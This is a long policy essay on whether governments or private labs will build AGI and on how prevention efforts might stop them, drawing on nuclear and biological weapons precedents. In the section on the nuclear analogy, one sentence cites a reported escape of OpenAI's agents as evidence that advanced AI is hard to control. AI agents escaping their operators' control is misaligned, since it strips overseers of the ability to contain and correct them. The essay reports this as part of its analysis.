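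The administration has done more to protect the companies. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In November 2026 the department set up a task force to defend American AI against foreign agents, criminal groups and fraudsters, as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports. Campaigners have no reason to object to catching spies, but the lawsuits target the state legislatures where they have had some success. This backing costs the government almost nothing, and for now it probably hinders prevention more than Genesis does.

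### China

Official Chinese policy mentions AGI, but it is hard to tell how seriously. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include any capable chatbot. Readers can therefore take the statement as a sign that China is racing for AGI or as ordinary industrial policy.

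At least one state-funded institute, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020, is more explicit about its aim. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, proposed in 2023 that China treat AGI as it had once treated its nuclear and satellite programmes. But Zhu doubts that large language models lead to AGI, and in 2024 the institute presented a virtual toddler called Tong Tong, meant to learn somewhat like a child. The institute could become very important if he is right about language models, but otherwise it is a modest research centre.

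The Chinese models closest to the frontier come from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Alibaba's chief executive has named superintelligence as a goal, and DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, has long said that it wants to build AGI. The state helps these companies to varying degrees. A joint investigation by the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help leading developers withstand heavy losses. *China's spies set sights on AI chips years before Nvidia scandal* (Buckley and Barnes) cites officials who say that Beijing's intelligence service has also set up a team to help companies buy or smuggle advanced chips. Many Chinese developers therefore fall somewhere between companies that the state funds and companies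 that it directs.

The largest public sum is for data centres. Udinmwen (2026), in *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out*, describes a Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on a national computing network that would use mostly Chinese chips. Even if spent in a single year, that would be about two-fifths of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026. Data centres can serve hospitals and factories as easily as an AGI project, so the plan is better evidence that China could later pursue AGI than that it has decided to.

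Analysts disagree about what holds Chinese developers back. Dir.bg's *Китай изостава в надпреварата за изкуствен интелект*, a Bulgarian news report, argues that money may be a bigger problem than American chip export controls. It cites a Rhodium Group estimate that China's large technology companies will invest about $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, while revenue from their own models covers less than 8% of that. Private AI investment in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and roughly $280 billion in the United States. The US-China commission's 2026 report instead attributes the gap in computing power mainly to the export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*.

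Whether Chinese developers mainly lack money or chips matters for prevention. If they lack money, the state could fund them itself, and would then have more say over their work. The Bulgarian report predicts that the industry's future will depend increasingly on whether the state is willing to pay. If developers mainly lack chips, a larger budget would help much less until Chinese factories can make better chips.

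Observers also disagree about Beijing's intentions. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have argued that China is seriously pursuing AGI, partly by routes that Americans neglect. The House committees see a plan to make other countries dependent on cheap Chinese models. They point out that the State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". A government could try to sell and spread its AI in this way without wanting AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues instead that shortages and official priorities push Chinese developers towards other kinds of progress.

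Many accounts also exaggerate how far the Chinese state manages the AI industry. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes brutal competition among Chinese AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with a single national project. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) uses the phrase "managed pluralism", which seems roughly accurate, since the party sets limits and priorities but many companies pursue their own plans within them.

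In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues that Americans who fear a Chinese project tend to treat plans as if they were results. She notes that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow down, nobody had a clear answer. But the House committees say China is no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding that a new Zhipu model can build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview did five months earlier.

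Both could be true, since a country may trail overall but nearly catch up in one field. The committees also say that much of China's apparent progress comes from copying the outputs of American models. If so, stopping the American laboratories would also slow the Chinese ones, because they would have no newer American models to copy. That weakens the usual argument that a pause would give the lead to a Chinese state project.

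### The Gulf and the middle powers

Several smaller states own more of their AI industry than the United States or China does, but they are further from building AGI. In the United Arab Emirates, the president's brother, who is also national security adviser, chairs the AI company G42. In 2025 the country announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, one gigawatt of which is for a project with OpenAI and other companies. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Humain, which plans data centres on a similar scale. Both countries rely on American chips, so the US government can limit what they build.

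Other governments mostly subsidise computing power or national models. India approved about $1.25 billion for its AI programme in 2024. In 2025 the European Union proposed €20 billion for a handful of "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and South Korea began choosing teams to develop Korean foundation models. These programmes are large by the standards of science policy, but none would pay for keeping up with the leading AI developers for long, so the middle-power project Leicht proposes would need several countries to pool their money.

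| Programme or group | Place on the scale of state backing | Is AGI the aim? | Money or compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| American frontier labs | The state is a customer and protects them from some regulation | Yes, for most | Mostly private; four technology companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026 |
| Genesis Mission | The state directs and largely funds it, openly | No, scientific productivity | More than $5 billion from agencies and $2.5 billion in help from industry |
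| Programme proposed by the US-China commission in 2024 | The state would fund and direct companies | Yes | Congress has not created it |
| Leading Chinese developers | Companies with varying amounts of state funding and direction | Yes, for some | About $139 billion from large technology companies in 2026, plus state help |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | State-funded institute | Yes | Small beside the companies |
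| Gulf data-centre projects | State-owned or state-linked companies | Mostly no | Several gigawatts planned, using American chips |

### Taking control without taking ownership

A government that wanted AGI could take control of a company that already has a laboratory instead of building its own. This kind of soft nationalisation would be cheaper and quicker than buying the company. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic early in 2026 shows how it might begin.

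Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million to supply AI to the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until the 27th to drop these restrictions. He threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act or to label it a supply-chain risk, which would keep military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. Anthropic replied that the threats were contradictory, because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it.

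Anthropic did not yield, and Hegseth did not use the Act. Instead, the administration announced the supply-chain label and told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline.

The dispute was about how the military could use a finished model, not who would build AGI. The Pentagon had other suppliers, so it could punish Anthropic without having to command it. If one company were far ahead of the rest, the government would find it harder to replace and would have a much stronger reason to use the Act to control it.

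Title I of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them first, which is how a DX rating works. It also lets the president allocate scarce materials and facilities. Lawyers disagreed about whether Title I would have let Hegseth demand a version of Claude without its restrictions, because Anthropic might have had to make a new product instead of delivering an existing one sooner. Title III lets the government finance production through purchases and loans. Title VII lets it collect information from industry, and a 2023 executive order by Biden relied on this kind of authority to make companies report their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

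The same law could therefore help a government speed up AGI work or monitor it. A president who wanted a halt would find the reporting powers useful. But the Act exists to increase production for national defence, and a court might well reject an attempt to use it to stop production altogether.

A government can also use export-control letters to decide who may use a model, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed, and classification rules to decide who may work on it and what they may publish. It can also acquire part of a company. In 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel and received a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto certain decisions without ordinary ownership. A golden share in an AI company could let the government block a merger or a move abroad, or perhaps the release of a model, depending on the terms.

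Seizing a whole company would be much harder. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. Congress could pass a new law allowing seizure, but the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners fair compensation, which would be an enormous sum for a leading AI company.

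People who expect soft nationalisation think the US government will add powers one at a time as its security worries grow, and take ownership only as a last resort. They note that Google's AI work is integrated with the rest of its business, and that the state can get most of what it wants without owning anything. Critics answer that this treats AI like any other industry. They argue that a government convinced that superintelligence would decide the balance of power could overcome the legal and financial difficulties, or acquire so many controls that formal ownership no longer mattered.

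The critics may be right about a crisis, but a crisis might also persuade a government to stop. A gradual move to government control is a bigger obstacle to prevention because each step would look like reasonable oversight. By the time officials controlled the work, they might depend on it for military planning and be unwilling to give it up.

Some people want the government to take full ownership. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the United States would start a government AGI project before the end of the decade, and he thought private start-ups were unfit to handle superintelligence. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues from the political left that AI is a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. After readers took this as a plea to rescue the companies, he explained in *No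 Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he wanted the companies expropriated and would never support a bailout.

Nationalisation could help prevent AGI, since a government can close laboratories it owns, but it could also defeat that aim. Clayton's belief that America must be first would give him a strong reason to keep confiscated laboratories running, perhaps with more money and secrecy than their former owners had. Campaigners who support public ownership in order to stop AGI are therefore relying on future officeholders to share their goal.

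### How often Washington has controlled a major innovation

Past innovations give a rough estimate of how likely a US government project is to build AGI first. An exploratory study used 27.5 important innovations from 1886 to 2023, collected by the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways. They included general-purpose technologies such as the computer, ambitious scientific goals, and inventions with both civilian and military uses. The study counted the government as in control if it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the technology succeeded. The kind of regulation AI companies face now would not count as control, but a joint project with a company might.

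By this standard the government controlled 7.7 of the 27.5 innovations, or 28%. (The fractions arise because several parties sometimes shared control.) The share was higher in wartime and for expensive projects:

| Group of innovations | Number of cases | Share under US government control |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 28% |
| During the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 35% |
| In peacetime | 12 | 19% |
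| Costing the equivalent of more than $1 billion | 8 | 38% |
| Costing less | 19.5 | 24% |

The study counted a project as expensive if its cost, as a share of national income, would equal more than $1 billion today. Since AGI will probably be expensive, the study also tried giving these projects three times as much weight, which raised the overall figure to 31%. A scenario with a ten-year cold war between the United States and China gave about 30%.

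These percentages depend on very few cases. If the government had controlled one more of the twelve peacetime innovations, the share would rise from 19% to about 28%, and most of the difference between wartime and peacetime would disappear. One case among the eight expensive projects changes that result by more than twelve percentage points. Nearly all the wartime cases fall between 1914 and 1991, so another feature of that period, such as the government's larger share of research spending, could explain the difference.

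Some of the study's classifications are also doubtful. It counted the aeroplane as free of government control because the Wright brothers worked privately, although aircraft makers worked largely for the state during the Second World War. It classified the decoding of the human genome the same way, even though the government started and largely funded the Human Genome Project. A critic pointed out that this approach would always class AI as a private invention, because researchers invented neural networks decades ago with little government involvement. The author accepted that the labels were imperfect but thought them reasonable on average. The data also leave out important innovations, including the gene-editing method CRISPR.

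The estimate assumes that somebody builds AGI, and it covers only an American government project, not a Chinese one. It is most useful as a check on overconfidence in either direction. Anyone who thinks a state project is inevitable has to explain why AGI would differ from most of the cases, including most of the expensive ones. Dismissing the possibility also requires a reason why such a costly technology, developed during a rivalry with China, would be less likely to come under state control than the average innovation.

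Almost all the laboratories that a prevention strategy has to stop over the next year or two are private, and the government contributes to the problem mainly by protecting and encouraging them. A halt lasting decades would give a determined state time to start its own project, and a roughly one-in-three chance of that would be far too high to ignore.

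## What happened when outsiders tried to stop state weapons programmes

No government is known to have tried to stop another government's AGI project, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear and biological weapons programmes. Since the 1940s, outsiders have bombed and sabotaged these programmes, threatened sanctions over them and offered governments rewards for ending them. They have often delayed a programme and sometimes ended one for good, but only in countries much weaker than themselves.

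### Bombing and sabotage

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was supplying to Iraq. The Israeli government feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a nuclear bomb. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, and people long cited the raid as proof that bombing stops weapons programmes.

Many scholars now doubt that the 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor set back Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. If so, destroying it cannot have delayed Iraq much. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before the raid and started one because of it. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) dates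 the start to September 1981, three months after the raid. Saddam Hussein funded the programme well and hid it from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. A decade later Iraq was close to having a bomb.

The raid does seem to have made a bomb harder for Iraq to build, as Israel wanted. Without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, which Braut-Hegghammer describes as harder and slower, and it ran the new programme very inefficiently. But the raid also seems to have made Saddam want a bomb more. Nobody can know whether it gained time overall, because that depends on what he would have done with an intact reactor. Defeat in 1991 finally stopped Iraq. The ceasefire terms forced it to admit UN inspectors, who found and dismantled an enrichment programme much larger than Western intelligence agencies had suspected.

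Syria is the strongest evidence that bombing can stop a weapons programme. On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that, according to American intelligence officials, held a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. Syria denied this, cleared the ruins and let IAEA inspectors visit the site only once. The agency concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor, and Syria is not known to have built another. Israel did not admit to the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for President Assad not to retaliate. But Syria had relied on one building and foreign help, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war. A state with several sites and its own experts could recover much more easily.

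Around 2009, a computer worm called Stuxnet infected the equipment that controlled Iran's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. It changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Estimates of the delay range from a few months to about two years. By 2013, Iran had installed some 19,000 centrifuges.

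A 2015 agreement limited Iran's programme more effectively. In return for sanctions relief, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and agreed not to enrich uranium beyond 3.67%. IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed its compliance. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). A bomb needs about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 60%.

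Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman said in July that it was probably closer to two years. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites came under attack again. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work never started.

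As of November 2026, outsiders do not know how much of Iran's nuclear programme survives. The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew best, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared another plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. They still have not seen it, and do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. They also cannot account for 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material.

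The strikes also ended an inspection system that had worked reasonably well. Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. Iran agreed in September 2025 to a procedure for letting inspectors return, but cancelled it two months later. Since then it has argued that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack. The US State Department is offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran's enemies would have more trouble finding the missing uranium now than before they attacked, though its disappearance does not prove that Iran, which denies wanting a bomb, has diverted it to weapons.

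The Business Times reports that Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. Whether or not the accusation is true, it points to a problem with both inspecting AI projects and threatening them. An attacker could use a list of data centres open to inspectors to choose targets, so a government that expects an attack has good reason to keep its most important sites off the list.

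### Pressure and bargains

South Korea and Taiwan both tried to build nuclear weapons while depending on the United States for their defence. In the early 1970s the US government withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea, and President Park Chung-hee, who doubted that the Americans would keep protecting his country, started a secret weapons programme. He arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. When US officials found out, they threatened to hold up financing for South Korea's civilian reactors and warned that the alliance was in danger. Park cancelled the purchase in early 1976. Some covert research probably continued until his assassination in 1979, but South Korea never built a bomb.

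Taiwan's programme took longer to stop. The government promised in 1976 not to extract plutonium, and the next year American officials made it dismantle some of its equipment. Work resumed in secret during the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the institute responsible, fled to the United States after informing the CIA about the programme for years. The US government then forced Taiwan to shut down its main research reactor permanently. Pressure had delayed the programme for about a decade, but ending it also required an informant.

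American officials asked both governments to give up their weapons work but let them keep their nuclear power stations, and both had a great deal to lose by refusing. No country has similar leverage over the United States or China, though smaller states that rely on American chips for their AI plans are in a position closer to Taiwan's.

Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, after years of sanctions and nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. American aircraft flew out the most sensitive equipment within weeks. The American invasion of Iraq in March 2003 may have frightened Muammar Gaddafi, but he had already been looking for a way out of the sanctions. That October, officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya was still far from having a bomb, with many of its centrifuge parts in crates, so Gaddafi gave up less than he would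 have with a working weapon.

In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and North Korean officials have since cited his death as a reason to keep nuclear weapons. Outsiders who want other governments to disarm therefore have to convince them that a bargain will last. Miller (2019), a political scientist at Dartmouth College, recommends prompt and meaningful relief from sanctions once a state agrees to stop, which he says may sometimes mean lifting sanctions imposed for other reasons. Anyone negotiating an agreement on AI would face a similar problem, because the United States withdrew from the 2015 agreement with Iran and a future American president could withdraw from an AI agreement too.

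South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons itself and then given them all up. It completed six in secret, despite an arms embargo and restrictions on nuclear trade. F. W. de Klerk ordered their dismantlement soon after he became president in 1989. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and he wanted his country to escape its isolation. Some critics suspect that he also did not want a Black-led government to inherit the bombs. Workers finished dismantling them in 1991. De Klerk revealed the programme in 1993, and IAEA inspectors found no sign that South Africa had kept any weapons material. Outside pressure failed to stop South Africa from building the bombs but probably made keeping them less attractive.

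### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. They worked on anthrax, smallpox, plague and other diseases at dozens of sites.

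In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Biopreparat, the programme's nominally civilian arm, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Foreign inspectors later visited some civilian sites, but Russia has never let them into its military biological laboratories.

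This is probably the most worrying precedent for an agreement to stop AI development. A superpower broke a ban for nearly twenty years, and its opponents could not prove it without a defector. But the convention had no inspection system, so the case is poor evidence about how an agreement with inspections would work. A biological laboratory is also easier to hide than a frontier data centre, since it can look like a vaccine factory and doesn't need a huge supply of electricity.

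### Studies of attacks and sanctions

Individual cases can mislead because people tend to remember dramatic successes and failures. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that governments targeted nuclear facilities or materials in states that had no nuclear weapons. That is too few to estimate precisely how often attacks work, and attackers presumably choose targets where they expect to succeed.

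*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, a statistical study by Fuhrmann and Kreps, covers every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a government attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear facilities. A history of violent conflict between the two countries made this much more likely, and the effect is unlikely to be due to chance (coefficient 2.845, standard error 1.006). In 2020 other researchers reran the original code on the original data and got the same result, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases. Attacks were also more likely when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic or had foreign-policy interests very different from the potential attacker's.

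Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. Governments were willing to accept severe consequences if they thought another country's bomb would seriously threaten them. If this applies to AI, a government that expected a rival's AGI to be decisive might attack even at great risk to itself. However, the study examined why governments decide to attack, so it doesn't show whether attacks work.

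The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* is fairly pessimistic on that second question. Precise strikes may halt a programme for a time, but they can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. The risk is greatest when the target already has advanced nuclear capabilities, because its experts know how to start again. Iraq after 1981 partly fits this description, and Iran may turn out to fit it better, but Syria does not because it depended on foreigners.

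Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made American sanctions against countries seeking nuclear weapons much more credible. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that sanctions since then have deterred countries from starting weapons programmes but have failed to stop programmes already under way. The paper examines countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, combining statistical analysis with histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes.

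Miller explains the contrast by which governments risk starting a weapons programme. Leaders whose countries depend heavily on the United States see the threat of sanctions and don't begin. Those who begin anyway mostly run isolated countries with less to lose, and they are the ones who end up under sanctions. Someone who looked only at the sanctions the United States imposed would therefore underestimate how useful the threat was. Pakistan and North Korea both tested nuclear weapons despite American sanctions, but nobody can list the countries that quietly decided not to try. In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Julia MacDonald called Miller's account of American sanctions from the mid-1970s onwards convincing.

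For AGI, this suggests that threats would work best on governments that have not yet started a serious project. India, South Korea or a Gulf state might decide that a frontier programme was not worth losing access to chips. The United States and China are much less likely to be deterred, because their companies are already far along and neither country depends on the other the way Taiwan depended on America.

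### Whether outsiders have ever stopped a great power

Outsiders have ended great-power weapons programmes only by winning a world war. During the Second World War, Norwegian commandos and Allied bombers repeatedly attacked a plant in Norway that supplied Germany with heavy water for its nuclear research. The attacks cut off this important material, but the German army had already decided in 1942 that a bomb was too distant to justify a huge effort. Defeat in the war ended Germany's programme and Japan's much smaller one.

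Nobody stopped the great powers that sought nuclear weapons after the United States. The United States had the only atomic bombs until 1949, and a few prominent Americans favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it built its own, but the government never did. Officials under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson considered strikes on China's nuclear sites and sounded out Soviet leaders about acting together. The Soviets were not interested, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Five years later, Soviet officials asked how the United States would react if they attacked China's nuclear facilities, but the Soviet Union, like the United States, did not attack.

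| Programme | What outsiders did | Delay | What the state did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed a reactor | Disputed | Started a secret programme and neared a bomb by 1991 |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor | Apparently permanent | Not known to have rebuilt |
| Iran, around 2009 | Sabotage by computer worm | A few months to two years | More than doubled its centrifuges |
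| Iran, 2015 | Limits in return for sanctions relief | About three and a half years of compliance | Exceeded the limits after the US withdrew |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Bombing in two wars | A few months to two years after the 2025 strikes; unknown now | Shut inspectors out of the bombed sites |
| South Korea, 1975–76 | US threats to the alliance and to nuclear finance | Lasting, apart from some research | Kept its civilian reactors |
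| Taiwan, 1976–88 | US pressure, helped by an informer | About ten years, then permanent | Resumed secretly before giving up |
| Libya, 2003 | Sanctions, interception and talks | Permanent | Handed over its equipment |
| South Africa, 1989–91 | Embargoes and isolation | Did not prevent six bombs | Dismantled them |
| Soviet Union, from 1972 | A treaty without inspections | None | Expanded its biological programme |
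| China, 1963–64 and 1969 | Two superpowers considered strikes | None | Tested its first bomb and built more |

Outsiders seldom tried very hard to stop a great power's weapons programme, so the record contains few real failures and is less conclusive than it looks. But they held back largely because an attack could have started a major war, and anyone who wanted to stop an American or Chinese AGI project by force would face the same danger. Under the proposed standoff known as MAIM, states would deter a bid for dominance through AI by threatening sabotage. Great powers would have to make that threat credible to each other, though they have so far sabotaged mostly weaker countries.

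However, great powers have sometimes stopped their own programmes. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, partly because the country already had a nuclear deterrent and biological weapons seemed to add little to it. Governments would find it harder to give up AGI, because many officials expect it to be very valuable.

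### How closely AI resembles nuclear technology

These precedents are useful only if a state AGI project resembles a weapons programme. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that researchers often use the comparison to identify policies that would fail for AI or to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and that it can serve these purposes even where the technologies differ. They often cite the Baruch Plan of 1946, a failed American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as a warning.

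*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published by AI Frontiers, argues against comparing AI with nuclear technology and identifies three differences. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium that outsiders can withhold. Even an old atomic bomb transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves.

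The first difference makes AI harder to stop. South Korea could stop its weapons work and keep generating electricity, because improving a power station does not turn it into a bomb. Improving a commercial AI model might turn it into AGI, so an agreement would have to stop the most valuable part of the industry at some level of capability. A large commercial AI industry might still expose a government to monitoring and sanctions, as nuclear power does. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that countries with nuclear power are no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Civilian programmes attract monitoring that can expose weapons work, and they give a government something to lose from sanctions.

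Advanced chips, like highly enriched uranium, are scarce because they are hard to make. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, dominates their production and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. This gives outsiders power over a project that needs new chips. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all learned to enrich uranium despite export controls, which suggests that this power won't last forever. Chipmaking is harder to copy, but China has more money and engineers than any of those countries had. AI Frontiers notes that large-scale smuggling has already weakened the controls on Nvidia's chips.

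Gradual improvement in AI makes it hard to know when to act. A nuclear test shows that a country has a bomb, but AGI might arrive without any comparable event. Hatz reports that governments also agree less about the danger of AI than they did about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting lead, which would make it more like the first atomic bomb. Outsiders would then have to stop the project before it succeeded, probably without having agreed on when it became dangerous.

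Large data centres are hard to conceal, but chips are not radioactive, and inspectors cannot swab walls for traces of past training, as they can for traces of uranium enrichment. According to Hatz, some researchers think verification could reach the standard of nuclear agreements if it focused on hardware and governments developed the methods early enough.

Bombing a data centre would not destroy copies of a finished model kept elsewhere, though the government would still need many chips to run a very large model. Nuclear programmes are only partly comparable, because Iran could have moved its enriched uranium before it was bombed but could not have copied it. Outsiders would do best to act before training was complete, but AI projects move much faster than the nuclear programmes that took a decade or more.

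*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, War on the Rocks, 2026) criticises comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, focusing on who controls each technology. Governments guard their nuclear weapons to prevent theft and unauthorised use, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their models as widely as they can. The American president, who can order a nuclear launch, is elected and can be impeached, while the heads of AI companies answer mainly to investors. Gibbons takes the escape of OpenAI's agents in July as evidence that advanced AI will be harder to control than warheads.

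Gibbons contrasts nuclear weapons with AI as companies build it now. If a government built AGI in a guarded laboratory and never sold access to it, much of the difference in custody would disappear. Outsiders would then face many of the difficulties they had with secret weapons programmes, and they could not expect a product release to reveal the project's progress.

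## Whether a few state projects are easier to stop than many companies

Some people who fear AGI would prefer a race between governments to one between companies, because they think two governments could agree to stop and many companies could not. Brian Tomasik made an early version of this argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). He was mostly worried about a race between states, but he thought it could easily be better than a "Wild West race among a dozen private AI developers", who might find compromise impossible. He also thought governments might impose a moratorium on private work once they understood the danger.

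A participant in the forum discussion of Tomasik's essay made the same point with game theory, arguing that the United States and China deal with each other repeatedly, so they can sign treaties and punish each other for breaking them, which is much harder among many unregulated companies. Another participant objected that governments want frightening things, and a third asked what that claim was based on.

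The case that two governments would be easier to stop than many companies is quite strong. Each government would know whom to watch and have spies and satellites to do it. Each could respond to cheating with sanctions or by restarting its own project. Companies have none of these powers, and if some of them stopped, a newcomer could take their place.

American companies may not be legally allowed to agree to stop. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that frontier labs slow down together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that this could look like competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation, which may breach the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Legal protection for joint research would only partly cover such an agreement. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had raised the same problem in June.

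Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. By October, companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

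Several current and former officials think that existing law already permits honest cooperation on safety. Their precedent is a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies they could share technical information about cyber threats. But warning a rival about a software flaw is very different from agreeing with it on when to release the next model, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the statement does not necessarily settle questions about pace or release dates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows contributors still debating the matter in November.

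Antitrust law makes companies harder to stop than state projects only if the companies want to stop by private agreement, which would require an exemption. It would not prevent Congress from ordering every American company to stop, or two governments from signing a treaty.

### Ten companies or two governments

An example with invented numbers shows why fewer projects might be easier to stop. Suppose that ten companies could each build AGI, that a halt fails if even one of them breaks it, and that each independently complies with probability 0.9. The probability that all ten comply is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If two state projects replaced the companies, the halt would be just as likely to hold even if each state independently complied with a probability of only 0.59, because 0.59 × 0.59 is also about 0.35.

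The result depends on the number of companies. In early 2025 Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could build models at or near the frontier. With six companies, the probability that all of them comply rises to 0.53, and each of the two states would need a 0.73 probability of complying to match it. Several more Chinese developers have since come close to the frontier, so ten is not an unreasonable figure now.

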